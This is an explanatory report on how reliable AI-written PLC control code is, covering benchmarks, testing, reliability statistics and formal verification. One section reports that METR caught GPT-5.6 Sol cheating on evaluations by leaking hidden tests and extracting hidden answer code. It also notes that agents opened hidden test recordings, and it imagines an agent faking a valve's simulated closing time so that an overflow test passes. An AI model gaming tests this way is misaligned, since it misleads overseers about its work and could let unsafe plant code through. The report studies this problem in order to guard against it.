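A safety violation in PLCWorld is a breach of a rule stated in the task, such as two conflicting commands, a movement into a forbidden area, or an operation that starts despite an interlock, which should block it until certain conditions hold. On easy tasks, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 1.67% of movement runs and in no material handling runs. On hard tasks, it broke a rule in 65.12% of movement runs and 32.24% of material handling runs.

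Completing a task and following the safety rules are separate results. In 71 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 758 successful runs, the program broke a safety rule. A factory test that checked only whether the part arrived would pass those runs. Of GPT-5.5's 504 failed runs, 289 had no observed violation. A factory would lose production time to such failures, but they would not necessarily endanger anyone.

These percentages can't be converted into the hourly failure rates that define a SIL. A program that breaks a rule under one condition will normally break it every time that condition arises, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often that happens. A separate safety function might also prevent any harm, although programs like those for the hard tasks would trigger it often.

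### The types of fault

In Chen and colleagues' study, a reviewer assigned a main cause to each of the 157 failures in which the program ran to the end. Wrong output updates accounted for 43, arithmetic and boundary errors for 35, and timing or call-order faults for 25. The rest involved resets and priorities, lost or overwritten memory, missed signal changes, starting values, and rounding. A second reviewer labelled a sample of 40 and agreed on 33, so the categories are reasonably clear, though one program can contain several defects. PLCWorld adds two types of error that matter only once equipment responds: assuming that an action has finished, and clashes between jobs.

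| Type of fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment order | The program overwrites a value that it still needs | The shift register that fills with zeros |
| Timing | A timer starts late, or works with an old input | The light that comes on one scan late |
| Arithmetic | A formula or a limit is slightly off | A counter that stops one item too late |
| Assumed completion | The program treats a command as if the action had already happened | The lift that rises before the gripper has hold |
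| Shared equipment | Two jobs issue commands that are sound alone and clash together | Two tanks that use one pump |

The light was late because the program called its timer before giving it the current sensor reading, so the timer used the reading from the previous scan. This mistake is easy to make in any PLC program. In the tank example, one extra scan adds only 0.2 cm to the peak level, but the delays add up when one late block feeds another.

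Arithmetic faults often occur at the edge of a range. If a batch should contain 10 items and the program stops the feeder when the count is "more than 10", an eleventh item gets in. A related weakness is a missing input check. One engineer who reviewed code for Yang and colleagues pointed out that a program should return an error or a default value when it receives a frequency of zero or below, because otherwise it could fail while running.

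Another comment in that review describes code that assumed an action had finished, this time in older equipment than a robot gripper. A program used the state of the buttons to decide whether a motor could switch between forward and reverse. The relays behind the buttons take time to act, so the buttons' state doesn't show what the motor is connected to at that moment. A reader who forgets about the relays would miss the error.

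A program can also wait for something that will never happen. One PLCWorld program would not release a part until the receiver confirmed that it had the part, and the program's automatically generated checks contained the same error. Among 3,331 runs that failed or broke a safety rule, 2,429 had not validly completed the task by the deadline. When Kim and colleagues doubled the time allowed, only 45 of these runs succeeded, so most of the programs were apparently stuck rather than slow.

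It is hard to tell from one piece of code whether shared equipment will be controlled correctly. If one pump fills two tanks, for example, each tank's program could pass every test alone, yet the program for the first tank to fill could switch the pump off while the other tank still needed it. Of GPT-5.5's 520 runs that failed or broke a rule, 30% involved conflicting or prohibited commands, and 24% broke rules about what may occupy a space or what must hold or support a part. Some runs fall into both groups.

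Testing a program alone can reveal faults of order, timing and arithmetic if the inputs are well chosen. Finding faults of assumed completion and shared equipment requires either tests with some model of the plant or a reviewer who knows how the equipment behaves.

### Retries and automatic repair

Commercial assistants can try again when a program fails, so results from a single attempt may understate how well they perform. Chen and colleagues built CycleGen, a method that also retries. It asks the model for five programs and tries once to repair each one that fails to compile. It then runs the candidates on tests that the same model wrote beforehand in a separate session, and picks the one that does best.

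CycleGen raised the share of correct programs from 74.63% to 83.31%, but the model processed about nine times as much text. More than half of the gain came from generating five programs and taking the first that passed the initial compiler check. Once repair was in place, using the model's own tests to choose among programs added only 1.62 percentage points. Raising the number of candidates from five to eight increased the text processed by another 39% with no improvement.

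The share of attempts that compiled but misbehaved was 10.30% with direct generation and 11.59% with CycleGen. CycleGen mainly replaced programs that did not compile with programs that did, some of which misbehaved.

Testing brought only a small gain, partly because the model's tests were often wrong too. In a trial on 24 tasks, the researchers ran 138 sets of these tests on the correct reference programs. Only 75 sets agreed with the reference in every case, so nearly half would have reported an error in a correct program.

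Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks. The 157 failures by five models occurred on 69 of the 301 tasks. If the failures had been independent and random, about 127 tasks would have had at least one failure. Some tasks are probably harder for every model, and some requirements may be easy to misread. A second model will therefore catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than their separate failure rates suggest.

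PLCWorld gives even less reason to expect current repair methods to help much. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in four published workflows, including AutoPLC, that generate a program and then check it. The workflows succeeded in 53% to 63% of cases, compared with 61% for direct generation in the matching run, and none of the differences was statistically clear. AutoPLC did better than direct generation on hard material-handling tasks and worse on hard movement tasks. On a sample of 18 tasks, the workflows typically used 3 to 45 times as much text as a direct attempt.

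Part of the explanation is that the checks rarely led to changes in the programs. On those 18 tasks, AutoPLC revised its first program twice and LLM4PLC five times, while the other two workflows each revised theirs ten times. The researchers also had to adapt the tools and limit their budgets, and the formal checks in two of the tools often ran out of time. The result is evidence against these versions of the workflows, but it doesn't show that better checks would be useless.

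### What the benchmarks leave out

Neither benchmark includes the strongest models available in late 2026. GPT-5.5 had the best direct-generation score in CycleBench and the best overall score in PLCWorld, and newer models would probably do better. It is less clear whether they would make fewer of the errors that compilers miss, since the stronger models in CycleBench had no consistent advantage on those. A commercial assistant can also read the whole project, simulate the machine and ask the engineer questions, which the models could not do in direct generation.

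Other limits could make the published results too favourable. Many of CycleBench's reference programs came from public code, so they may have been in the models' training data. PLCWorld's tasks are new, but its simulator leaves out contact forces and the bending of parts, and the researchers have not compared it with measurements on physical equipment. Both benchmarks test writing a new program from a full description, whereas an engineer at an existing plant more often has to change an old program without breaking the rest of it.

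Both also use only Structured Text, while many plants run programs that engineers drew as diagrams. *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models* compares the two forms for models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and reports more errors in function block diagrams, where the model must keep many cross-references consistent. The success rates for Structured Text may therefore overstate how well models write programs for such plants.

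Most of the PLCWorld tasks resemble manufacturing, with grippers, conveyors and rotating tables. The AutoPLC tasks include some functions for building automation, but Yang and colleagues don't report separate results for them. Neither benchmark tests firmware for protection relays, inverters or brake computers. Firmware for relays and vehicles is usually written in C, which appears far more often than Structured Text in models' training data, so models might make fewer syntax errors in it. But this firmware often has to respond within tighter deadlines, and success rates on a simulated conveyor are a poor guide to the effect of either difference.

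Security also needs separate tests. A program could match its reference at every scan and still obey a forged command, because CycleBench tests programs only on the inputs in its scenarios. PLCWorld's safety rules likewise cover only the hazards written into each task. An attacker might be able to exploit the missing input checks that Yang and colleagues' reviewers noticed, but nobody in that study tried.

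Human engineers did not attempt the same tasks in CycleBench or PLCWorld, so the results can't show whether AI systems make more mistakes than people do. The reference programs can't serve as a human baseline because the researchers checked and corrected them before using them as the standard. HSE's incident figures can't either, because they don't measure how often an engineer's first draft is wrong. A fair comparison would give engineers and AI systems the same requirements, put both sets of programs through the same review and tests, and count the faults that remained.

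## What can testing establish about AI-written control code?

CycleBench and PLCWorld could count wrong programs because they had correct ones for comparison. An engineer who receives a program from an AI system usually has no correct version to compare it with and has to rely on tests. Tests can show that the program worked in the situations they covered, and a long run without failures puts an upper limit on how often it fails. But engineers can establish only modest limits this way, and each limit applies to a single version of the program. If an AI system changes the program every week, engineers have to start a new run every week.

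### From one block of code to the real plant

A unit test runs one piece of the program alone on an ordinary computer. The tester supplies inputs, runs one or more scans and compares the outputs with expected values. Unit tests can reveal faults of order, arithmetic and timing. For the tank, one test would raise the level from 150 to 170 cm and check that the valve is open, and another would lower it from 190 to 170 cm and check that the valve is closed. Tools for CODESYS and Beckhoff controllers run unit tests automatically, but engineers have to write them by hand. Engineers often neglect this and leave testing to factory acceptance or commissioning, according to *Automated Control Logic Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (Koziolek, Ashiwal and colleagues, 2024).

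The two-second timer would pass a unit test because the valve command ends two seconds after the level reaches 190 cm, as the code specifies. Only a simulation that includes the plant would reveal the overflow. It can also expose faults that arise when code assumes an action has finished or when equipment is shared. The tester still has to choose the right conditions. If water flows in at 1.9 cm per second instead of 2, the level peaks at 199.7 cm, and a test that checks only for overflow passes.

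Next, engineers connect the real controller to the simulated plant for hardware-in-the-loop testing. This can reveal slow scans, wrongly scaled signals and differences between compilers. *Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026) reports one such difference between two tools that run Structured Text on a PC. When converting a number to a time, one tool treats the number as seconds and the other as milliseconds, because the standard leaves the choice to the vendor. If an AI system writes 2000 to mean two seconds, a controller that counts in seconds will wait for more than half an hour. Engineers can also cut the power or disconnect a sensor during these tests without endangering anyone.

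Some faults depend on the environment in which a program runs. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a program whose developer had assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

Commissioning is the first test on the plant itself. It can reveal crossed wires, a badly mounted sensor, or a slow valve. A valve that takes 4 seconds to close instead of 3 would raise the tank's worst-case peak from 196.2 to 198.2 cm, even without the timer. But engineers are unlikely to test a failed sensor by filling a petrol tank to the brim, so commissioning covers fewer dangerous situations than simulation does.

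An AI agent can repeat unit tests and simulations after every edit, but it cannot repeat the on-site tests done at commissioning. As a result, many edits will probably reach the equipment with less on-site testing than the original program received.

### What coverage measures

Coverage describes how much of a program the tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once. Decision coverage also requires each decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the avionics standard DO-178 requires for the most critical aircraft software, goes further. The tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. Take a rule for a pump:

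```
run_pump := level_low AND valve_open AND NOT stop_pressed;
```

One test gives full statement coverage and two give full decision coverage. MC/DC needs four:

| Test | level_low | valve_open | stop_pressed | run_pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE |
| 2 | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE |
| 3 | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE | FALSE |
| 4 | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE |

Tests 2, 3 and 4 each change one condition from test 1, and the pump stops each time. Trying every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions, MC/DC can take as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

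If the AI system left out the stop button, the rule would have only two conditions, and three tests could achieve full MC/DC without pressing it. Coverage measures only the code that exists, so it can't reveal missing code. Koziolek, Ashiwal and colleagues found a real case in a block that ChatGPT had written to convert decimal numbers to hexadecimal. One set of tests ran every statement and passed, yet the block gave wrong results for negative numbers.

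Tests with full coverage can also miss a wrong number. In the tank program, tests at 198, 140 and 170 cm make each decision both true and false, which is full MC/DC because each decision has only one condition. The same tests pass if the program closes the valve at 195 cm instead of 190, although the tank then overflows. Mutation analysis looks for such gaps by making small changes to the program, such as replacing 190 with 195, and checking whether any test fails. Pynguin, the test generator that Ebrahimi Salari and colleagues used on PLC programs translated into Python, includes mutation analysis.

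Testing every path through a program is more thorough than running every statement, but the number of paths grows quickly. Koziolek, Ashiwal and colleagues estimate that one block of just over 200 lines, with 16 timers, needs at least 11 tests to run every statement and probably hundreds to follow every path.

Chang and Khan's experiment shows that a perfect test result can be misleading. They gave Claude recordings of the inputs and outputs of 47 PLC programs and asked it to write programs that behaved the same way. Forty-three of Claude's programs matched their recordings on all 4,000 scans. The researchers then tried inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault, and only 12 matched throughout. One pulse generator matched every scan of its recording but only 13% of the new scans. Most errors were in branches that had not run during the recording.

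For 31 of the imperfect programs, new agents also received a recording that reached these branches. Average agreement on further unseen inputs rose from 80% to 98%, though 11 of the 31 still made errors. The agents had no written requirements and had to guess whatever the recordings left out, so a model with a good specification should do better. However, a tester who relies on the same recordings could not detect those errors.

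### How much a run without failures proves

A long run can limit how often a program fails, even if nobody knows which faults it contains. The calculation starts with a model that Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use. Suppose the program fails with the same small probability *p* on each input and handles *K* inputs per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

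(1 − p)^(KT) ≈ e^(−λT), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

If λ is high, a long run without failures would take a great deal of luck. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this luck would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for SIL 3, requires 30 million hours of testing without a failure. That is about 3,400 years on one device or 125 days on 10,000 devices. For 99% confidence, Ladkin and Littlewood give 46 million hours.

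Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, find a similar limit using Bayesian statistics, which combine prior beliefs with evidence. An observer who starts with no useful beliefs about a program and sees it run for a year without failure can give it only an even chance of running another year without failure. Claiming much more requires strong evidence from other sources.

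Fixing faults as testing finds them has diminishing returns, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones take ever longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units as testing continued, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the drop in another program's failure rate after each fix. They estimated that to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, its developers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

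Functions that act only on demand are easier to test. Ladkin and Littlewood's figures imply that 3,000 demands without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 demands. Filling the tank from 150 to 190 cm and closing the valve takes 23 seconds, so 3,000 simulated runs would take about 19 hours at normal speed and much less on a fast computer. Engineers could repeat the runs after every AI edit, with varied flows and faults.

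Faster simulation also has limits. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing allows far more testing than in 1993, but argue that doubts about the test equipment matter more as testing increases. For example, the oracle, which decides if an output is right, may itself be wrong. They also argue that what engineers can establish depends on the system and the evidence, and so reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them.

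### What frequent edits do to the count

On the strictest reading, each edit creates a new program with no operating hours. If a new version is released every week to 10,000 devices, each version runs for 1.68 million device-hours before it is replaced. If no failures occur in that time, the data support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The table applies the same formula, 3/T, to other cases with no failures, where T is the total operating hours.

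| Time between versions | One device | 100 devices | 10,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.3 × 10⁻¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 week | 1.8 × 10⁻² | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30 days | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 125 days | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 year | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

With daily releases, even 10,000 devices don't accumulate enough operating time to demonstrate SIL 1. The last column applies mainly to firmware, since an application program may run on only one controller. The operator gets each bound only when about to replace the version it describes.

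These figures rest on assumptions that are hard to meet. The test must represent later use, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the pattern of inputs must be identical, not merely similar. Their example is software with a maintenance mode triggered by a particular combination of inputs. A site where that combination occurs by accident could see repeated failures, even if the software has an excellent record elsewhere. A large number of operating hours does not make a test representative. In a cold country, 10,000 building controllers that run from May to early September collect 30 million hours without ever operating in frost.

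Someone must also notice every failure. Chang and Khan note that plants typically record one sample per second, so if a controller scans every 10 milliseconds, 99 of every 100 scans go unrecorded. Many of the errors in CycleBench lasted only a few scans and could be missed this way. The assumption that test results are independent is less of an obstacle than it seems. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to calculate a cautious bound without it, by including doubts about independence in the calculation.

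### Can evidence carry over to a new version?

Even a one-line edit can justify resetting the count to zero, because one line is enough to add a two-second delay. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that in some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, offer a middle way. Engineers state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose the old version is known to fail on 1 demand in 10,000 and engineers are 99% confident in the new one. The remaining 1% could hide a program that always fails, so the expected probability of failure could be as high as

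1 − (1 − 0.0001) × 0.99 ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1 in 100. That is a hundred times worse than the old version, all because of a 1% doubt.

Tests soon rule out the worst possibilities, because a program that fails often would be unlikely to pass them. Under a formula in the same paper, 1,000 representative demands without failure reduce the worst-case expected probability of failure per demand to about 1.04 in 10,000. Even with only 90% initial confidence, it falls to about 1.4 in 10,000. Without any evidence from the old version, the same tests support a 95% upper bound of 30 in 10,000. The comparison is loose, because an expected value is less demanding than a 95% bound, but it suggests that evidence from the old version can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed.

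Being 99% confident that an edit has not made a program worse is hard to justify. About 10% of directly generated programs in CycleBench compiled but misbehaved, so successful compilation would not justify that confidence, though the benchmark tested new programs and not small edits. The risk also accumulates over repeated edits. If each weekly edit has an independent 1% chance of making the program worse, the chance that none of 52 edits does so is only 59%. Testers also first need to establish the old version's failure rate, which may be impossible if that version runs for only a week.

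Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old version's estimated reliability as the starting point for the new one, because this gives results that are too optimistic even when the new version is certain to be better. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, extend the cautious approach to claims that a system is "proven in use" or at least equivalent to an older one. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive a bound for a whole system from failure-free tests of its components. This method might suit an edit confined to one component, if the edit does not change how the others behave.

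### Tests that AI systems write

AI systems can also write tests, which would help with the shortage of unit tests. In 2024, Koziolek, Ashiwal and colleagues had GPT-4 write tests for ten function blocks. They gave it only the code, without a separate specification, and it produced a table of inputs and expected outputs, which a tool turned into runnable tests. The researchers compared a simple request with a longer one that asked for boundary values and high coverage.

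GPT-4's test inputs were often useful, and its tests for most of the blocks reached high statement coverage, but the expected outputs were much less reliable. For a block that calculates a checksum, the tests ran every statement, but GPT-4 had made up the expected outputs. For a sine wave generator, every expected value was wrong. Some tests failed because the tool could not simulate timers running out. Engineers had to correct many of the tests, but the tests still had some value, since the longer request exposed the hexadecimal converter's error with negative numbers.

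GPT-4 is now an old model, but the model-written tests in the CycleBench study also often rejected correct programs. These false alarms waste time, and an agent may wrongly change a correct program to satisfy the test. An error shared by the code and the test is more dangerous, because the faulty code then passes.

It therefore makes sense to let AI systems propose test inputs but take the expected results from somewhere else. For one mathematical block, GPT-4 calculated the expected results with a function from an established Python library, and 80% of its tests then passed. Engineers can also write rules that must always hold, such as "the level stays below 198 cm", and check them in every simulated run. Chang and Khan used 275 rules from the developers of 30 of their programs. The original programs, which people had accepted as the reference, broke two of these rules. In one case, an operator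 could lower a capacity limit below the number of items already counted.

### Agents that pass tests without doing the task

An AI agent that works until its tests pass may find a way to pass them without doing the task. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, observed this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup.

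The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test comprised more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR scored the results in three ways:

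| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It also says that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate might differ in an engineering tool. OpenAI had the right to review the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. The tasks did not involve control code, but an agent could cheat similarly in a plant project. Suppose it writes a program that closes the tank's valve at 195 cm, and in simulation the tank overflows, with the level peaking at 201.2 cm. The agent could fix the program by lowering the threshold, or it could cheat by shortening the simulated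 valve's closing time from 3 seconds to 1. The simulated peak would then fall to 197.2 cm and the test would pass, but the real tank would still overflow.

Hidden tests help catch programs that fit only the visible cases. In Chang and Khan's study, 43 of 47 programs matched the visible recording exactly, but only 25 of 45 matched a hidden one. These tests protect against this problem only if the agent cannot see them. Two of the early agents opened a hidden recording, so the researchers excluded them from the hidden-recording comparison. The researchers also removed the original programs from the computer before each run. For control code, engineers could go further and keep the hidden tests and the plant model on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach.

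Even then, an agent that can submit unlimited versions could learn from repeated results and find an acceptable threshold by trial and error, without getting the underlying logic right. Chang and Khan allowed each agent three checks and used a new random sequence of inputs for the final comparison. Hidden tests also can't make up for a mistake by the people who wrote them. If engineers themselves enter 1 second for the valve's closing time, the program that orders closure at 195 cm will pass every time.

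## What can formal proof establish, and where does it stop?

Formal verification uses a tool to prove mathematically that a program obeys a written rule for every possible sensor reading, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone chose. It also suits frequently edited software, because engineers can often repeat a proof in seconds or minutes after a change, while a count of failure-free hours has to restart from zero. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the program and to the rule as written. If either is wrong, a tank could still overflow even though the proof is valid.

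### Model checking, step by step

In model checking, a tool explores every state a program can reach. CERN built a platform for this called PLCverif, which Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez (2022), in *PLCverif*, describe. Take a version of the tank program that closes the valve at 195 cm:

```
IF level >= 195 THEN
    open_valve := FALSE;
ELSIF level <= 150 THEN
    open_valve := TRUE;
END_IF;
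```

1. PLCverif translates the program into states and transitions. A state here consists of the level reading and the valve command at the end of a scan, and a transition is one scan. From "170 cm, open", a new reading of 180 leads to "180 cm, open" and a reading of 196 leads to "196 cm, closed". Any reading may follow any other, because the model contains no tank.
2. The engineer writes the requirement by filling the gaps in a ready-made sentence: if one condition holds at the end of a cycle, another must hold too. PLCverif converts this into temporal logic, a notation for how a system behaves over time. With G for "always", → for "implies" and ¬ for "not", the rule is G (level ≥ 195 → ¬open_valve).
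3. PLCverif removes parts of the program that cannot affect the answer and passes the rest to a model checker such as nuXmv, which searches the reachable states for one that breaks the rule.
4. The engineer gets either a proof or a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that leads to a violation.

The tank program obeys this rule in every state, so the result is a proof. Suppose the engineer had instead required the valve to be open only at or below 150 cm. The counterexample would be a reading of 140 cm followed by one of 170 cm, with the valve still open. The program should behave this way, so the engineer would have to correct the requirement. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) describes CERN's use of PLCverif on a system that protects people around one of its accelerators. Model checking led engineers to improve the specification and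 fix bugs in the program before commissioning.

Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC*, used their own tool to check a stairwell-light program and found mistakes in both the specification and the program. Their first rule allowed the light to be on only while the motion sensor or the manual switch was on. The tool found a counterexample in two scans, but the rule was wrong, because a timer is supposed to keep the light on for 20 seconds after someone passes. The tool also warned that the program could set and reset the manual switch in the same scan. This was a real bug that meant the switch could never turn the light on, and nothing in the diagram showed it.

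### State explosion and bounded checking

The tank program is tiny, but each variable multiplies its number of states. If the controller stores the level as a 16-bit number, there are 65,536 possible readings and, with the valve command, 131,072 states. The two-second timer, whose elapsed time might take 32,768 values, brings the total to about 4.3 billion. This growth is called state explosion. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues name numeric variables as one of the main obstacles to verification at CERN, where some projects were still too large for PLCverif in 2022.

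Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior measured the effect on ladder diagrams in *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), an earlier paper on their tool. nuXmv took 0.04 seconds on a program without timers and about 86 seconds with two timers or counters. With eight, it had not finished after two minutes. Their tool took less than 0.2 seconds each time. It uses an SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical and arithmetic conditions without listing every value. The researchers also wrote the translation into nuXmv's language, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

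Bounded checking also limits the work by examining only a fixed number of scans. It finds many bugs quickly but cannot rule out bugs that appear after those scans. If each scan takes 0.1 second, a 20-scan check covers two seconds, so it could miss a fault that appears just after the two-second timer runs out.

A method called *k*-induction can remove the limit. The tool first shows that the rule holds for the first *k* scans. It then shows that whenever the rule has held for *k* scans in a row, it also holds in the next one. Together, these two results cover every scan. In the later paper, Dantas and colleagues used this method to prove 127 of 241 program variants safe, and none of the tool's verdicts contradicted the corrected benchmark labels. However, 217 of the variants came from the benchmark's creators, and only 13 of the proofs involved a timer or counter. In two further sets of programs,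 where the rule depended on a longer history, the tool found the bugs but could not prove that any of the safe versions were safe.

Timers are a problem for PLCverif too. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it with nuXmv on AI-written programs. The setup could neither prove nor refute any of the 174 requirements for programs with on-delay timers, mostly because of unsupported constructs and failed translations.

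### Deductive proof

Deductive proof avoids the search through states. A person or an AI system writes a contract for a piece of code, and a tool derives from the code that the contract always holds. Dafny is a programming language built for this, Verus does the same for programs in Rust, and Lean is a more general language for mathematical proofs. In Dafny, one scan of the tank program could look like this:

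```
method Scan(level: int, was_open: bool)
    returns (open_valve: bool)
  ensures level >= 195 ==> !open_valve
{
  if level >= 195 { open_valve := false; }
  else if level <= 150 { open_valve := true; }
  else { open_valve := was_open; }
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the postcondition, which must be true when the code finishes. Dafny turns the code and the postcondition into logical formulas and gives them to a solver. The proof covers every whole number, so a larger range of readings adds no states to search. But for code with loops or memory, someone usually has to supply an invariant, a fact that stays true at every step. Finding a good one can take an expert longer than writing the code.

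*A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*, by Salari, Enoiu and colleagues, applies this approach to 13 program units from an industrial electropneumatic brake system. They translated the existing diagrams into Python, filled in missing behaviour by hand, and had a language model draft the framework for the proofs. People then corrected the contracts and assumptions. All 13 units passed verification, although one proof covered only an abstract version of the requirements. The work also exposed a bug in the verifier, which its developers fixed.

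### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Both methods can prove that the tank program commands the valve to close whenever the reading is 195 cm or more. The tank can still overflow, because in the worst case the level reaches 201.2 cm before the valve has shut. The proof is valid, but it covers only the valve command, not the water level.

A better rule would be "the level always stays below 200 cm". The current model can't be used to prove it, because it lets any reading follow any other, including a jump straight to 200 cm. Engineers have to add a model of the tank in which the level rises by at most 0.2 cm per scan and water keeps flowing for 30 scans after the order to close. A checker could then refute the 195 cm program with a run that overflows the tank, and prove that the level under the 190 cm program never exceeds 196.2 cm. This proof depends on the figures for the pump and the valve.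 If the site installs a pump that raises the level by 3.3 cm per second, the level can reach 200.2 cm and the proof no longer applies to the plant.

A rule can also be too weak. A program that never opens the valve satisfies every rule given so far, but the tank stays empty. The specification therefore has to state when the valve must open as well as when it must close.

Rules can also conflict. In an example from Dantas and colleagues' earlier paper, a program runs motor A, waits, then stops it and starts motor B. The first rule forbids the motors from running together, and the second forbids B from running while A is off. The tool proved that the program obeys the first rule and found that it violates the second. The researchers present this violation as a real defect in the program, but the two rules as published together forbid B from ever running, so the fault appears to lie in the specification.

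### Returning the checker's output to the model

A counterexample shows exactly which inputs cause a failure, which makes it useful feedback for a language model. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system built on this idea. A model drafted a design and then wrote the Structured Text. A syntax checker and nuXmv checked for errors, which the system returned to the model for another attempt, and a person could step in. The success rate rose from 47% to 72%, and experts' average rating of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, so these results are now dated.

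Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) objected in *Agents4PLC* that LLM4PLC formally checked the design, which left the generated code's correctness in doubt. Their system checks the code itself. One agent retrieves reference material, another makes several plans, and a third writes the program. A compiler and a formal verifier then check the program, and a debugging agent turns any errors into advice for the next attempt. If a plan still fails after a set number of rounds, the system tries the next one.

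In one worked example, an LED should light when the first button is pressed and the second is not. The generated program does this correctly. However, the property shown requires only that the LED be on in that situation, so a program that left the LED on permanently would also pass.

Liu and colleagues also published 117 tasks with formal requirements for testing such systems. PLC engineers audited the tasks for Tu and colleagues and found defects in the checking criteria of 43, more than a third. The reviewers revised 53 tasks in total, correcting wrong constants, contradictions and thresholds that the task description did not support. They also found tautologies, which are true of any program. People had checked the original benchmark, so such mistakes are evidently not easy to see even in formal notation.

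Tu and colleagues then ran several systems on the repaired tasks with seven 2026 models. A program passed if the checker proved at least 80% of its properties, and properties without a verdict counted as failures.

| System | Average pass rate, seven models | Pass rate with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent without tools | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 79.5% |
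| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% |

Each task has about five properties, so a program can violate one and still pass, and that one might be the rule that prevents an accident. The table also gives little evidence that formal feedback helped. AutoPLC, which repairs programs using compiler errors, did about as well as Agents4PLC, which uses feedback from a formal checker, even though the final programs were scored with the same kind of checker. In PLCWorld, workflows with added checks did no better than direct generation. Tu and colleagues, who built SemaPLC, did not measure how much results vary between runs, so the small differences mean little.

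### AI systems that write the code and its proof

Other researchers ask a model for the proof as well as the program. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. On the narrower task of verifying Dafny programs, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes DafnyBench, the established test of this kind, in which a model receives code and a specification and adds the missing proof hints. However, the programs in some Dafny benchmarks average only 19 lines, according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026).

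Success is much rarer when a model starts from plain English and must write the specification too. On VERINA, a set of 189 such tasks in Lean, OpenAI's o3 got 72.6% of the code and 52.3% of the specifications right, but only 4.9% of the proofs, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). In early results on CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, no leading model produced complete verified programs at a meaningful rate.

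Newer models write better code, but the gap remains. *VeriContest* (2026) uses problems from programming competitions and scores each part separately:

| Model | Code | Specification | Proof, given the other two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |

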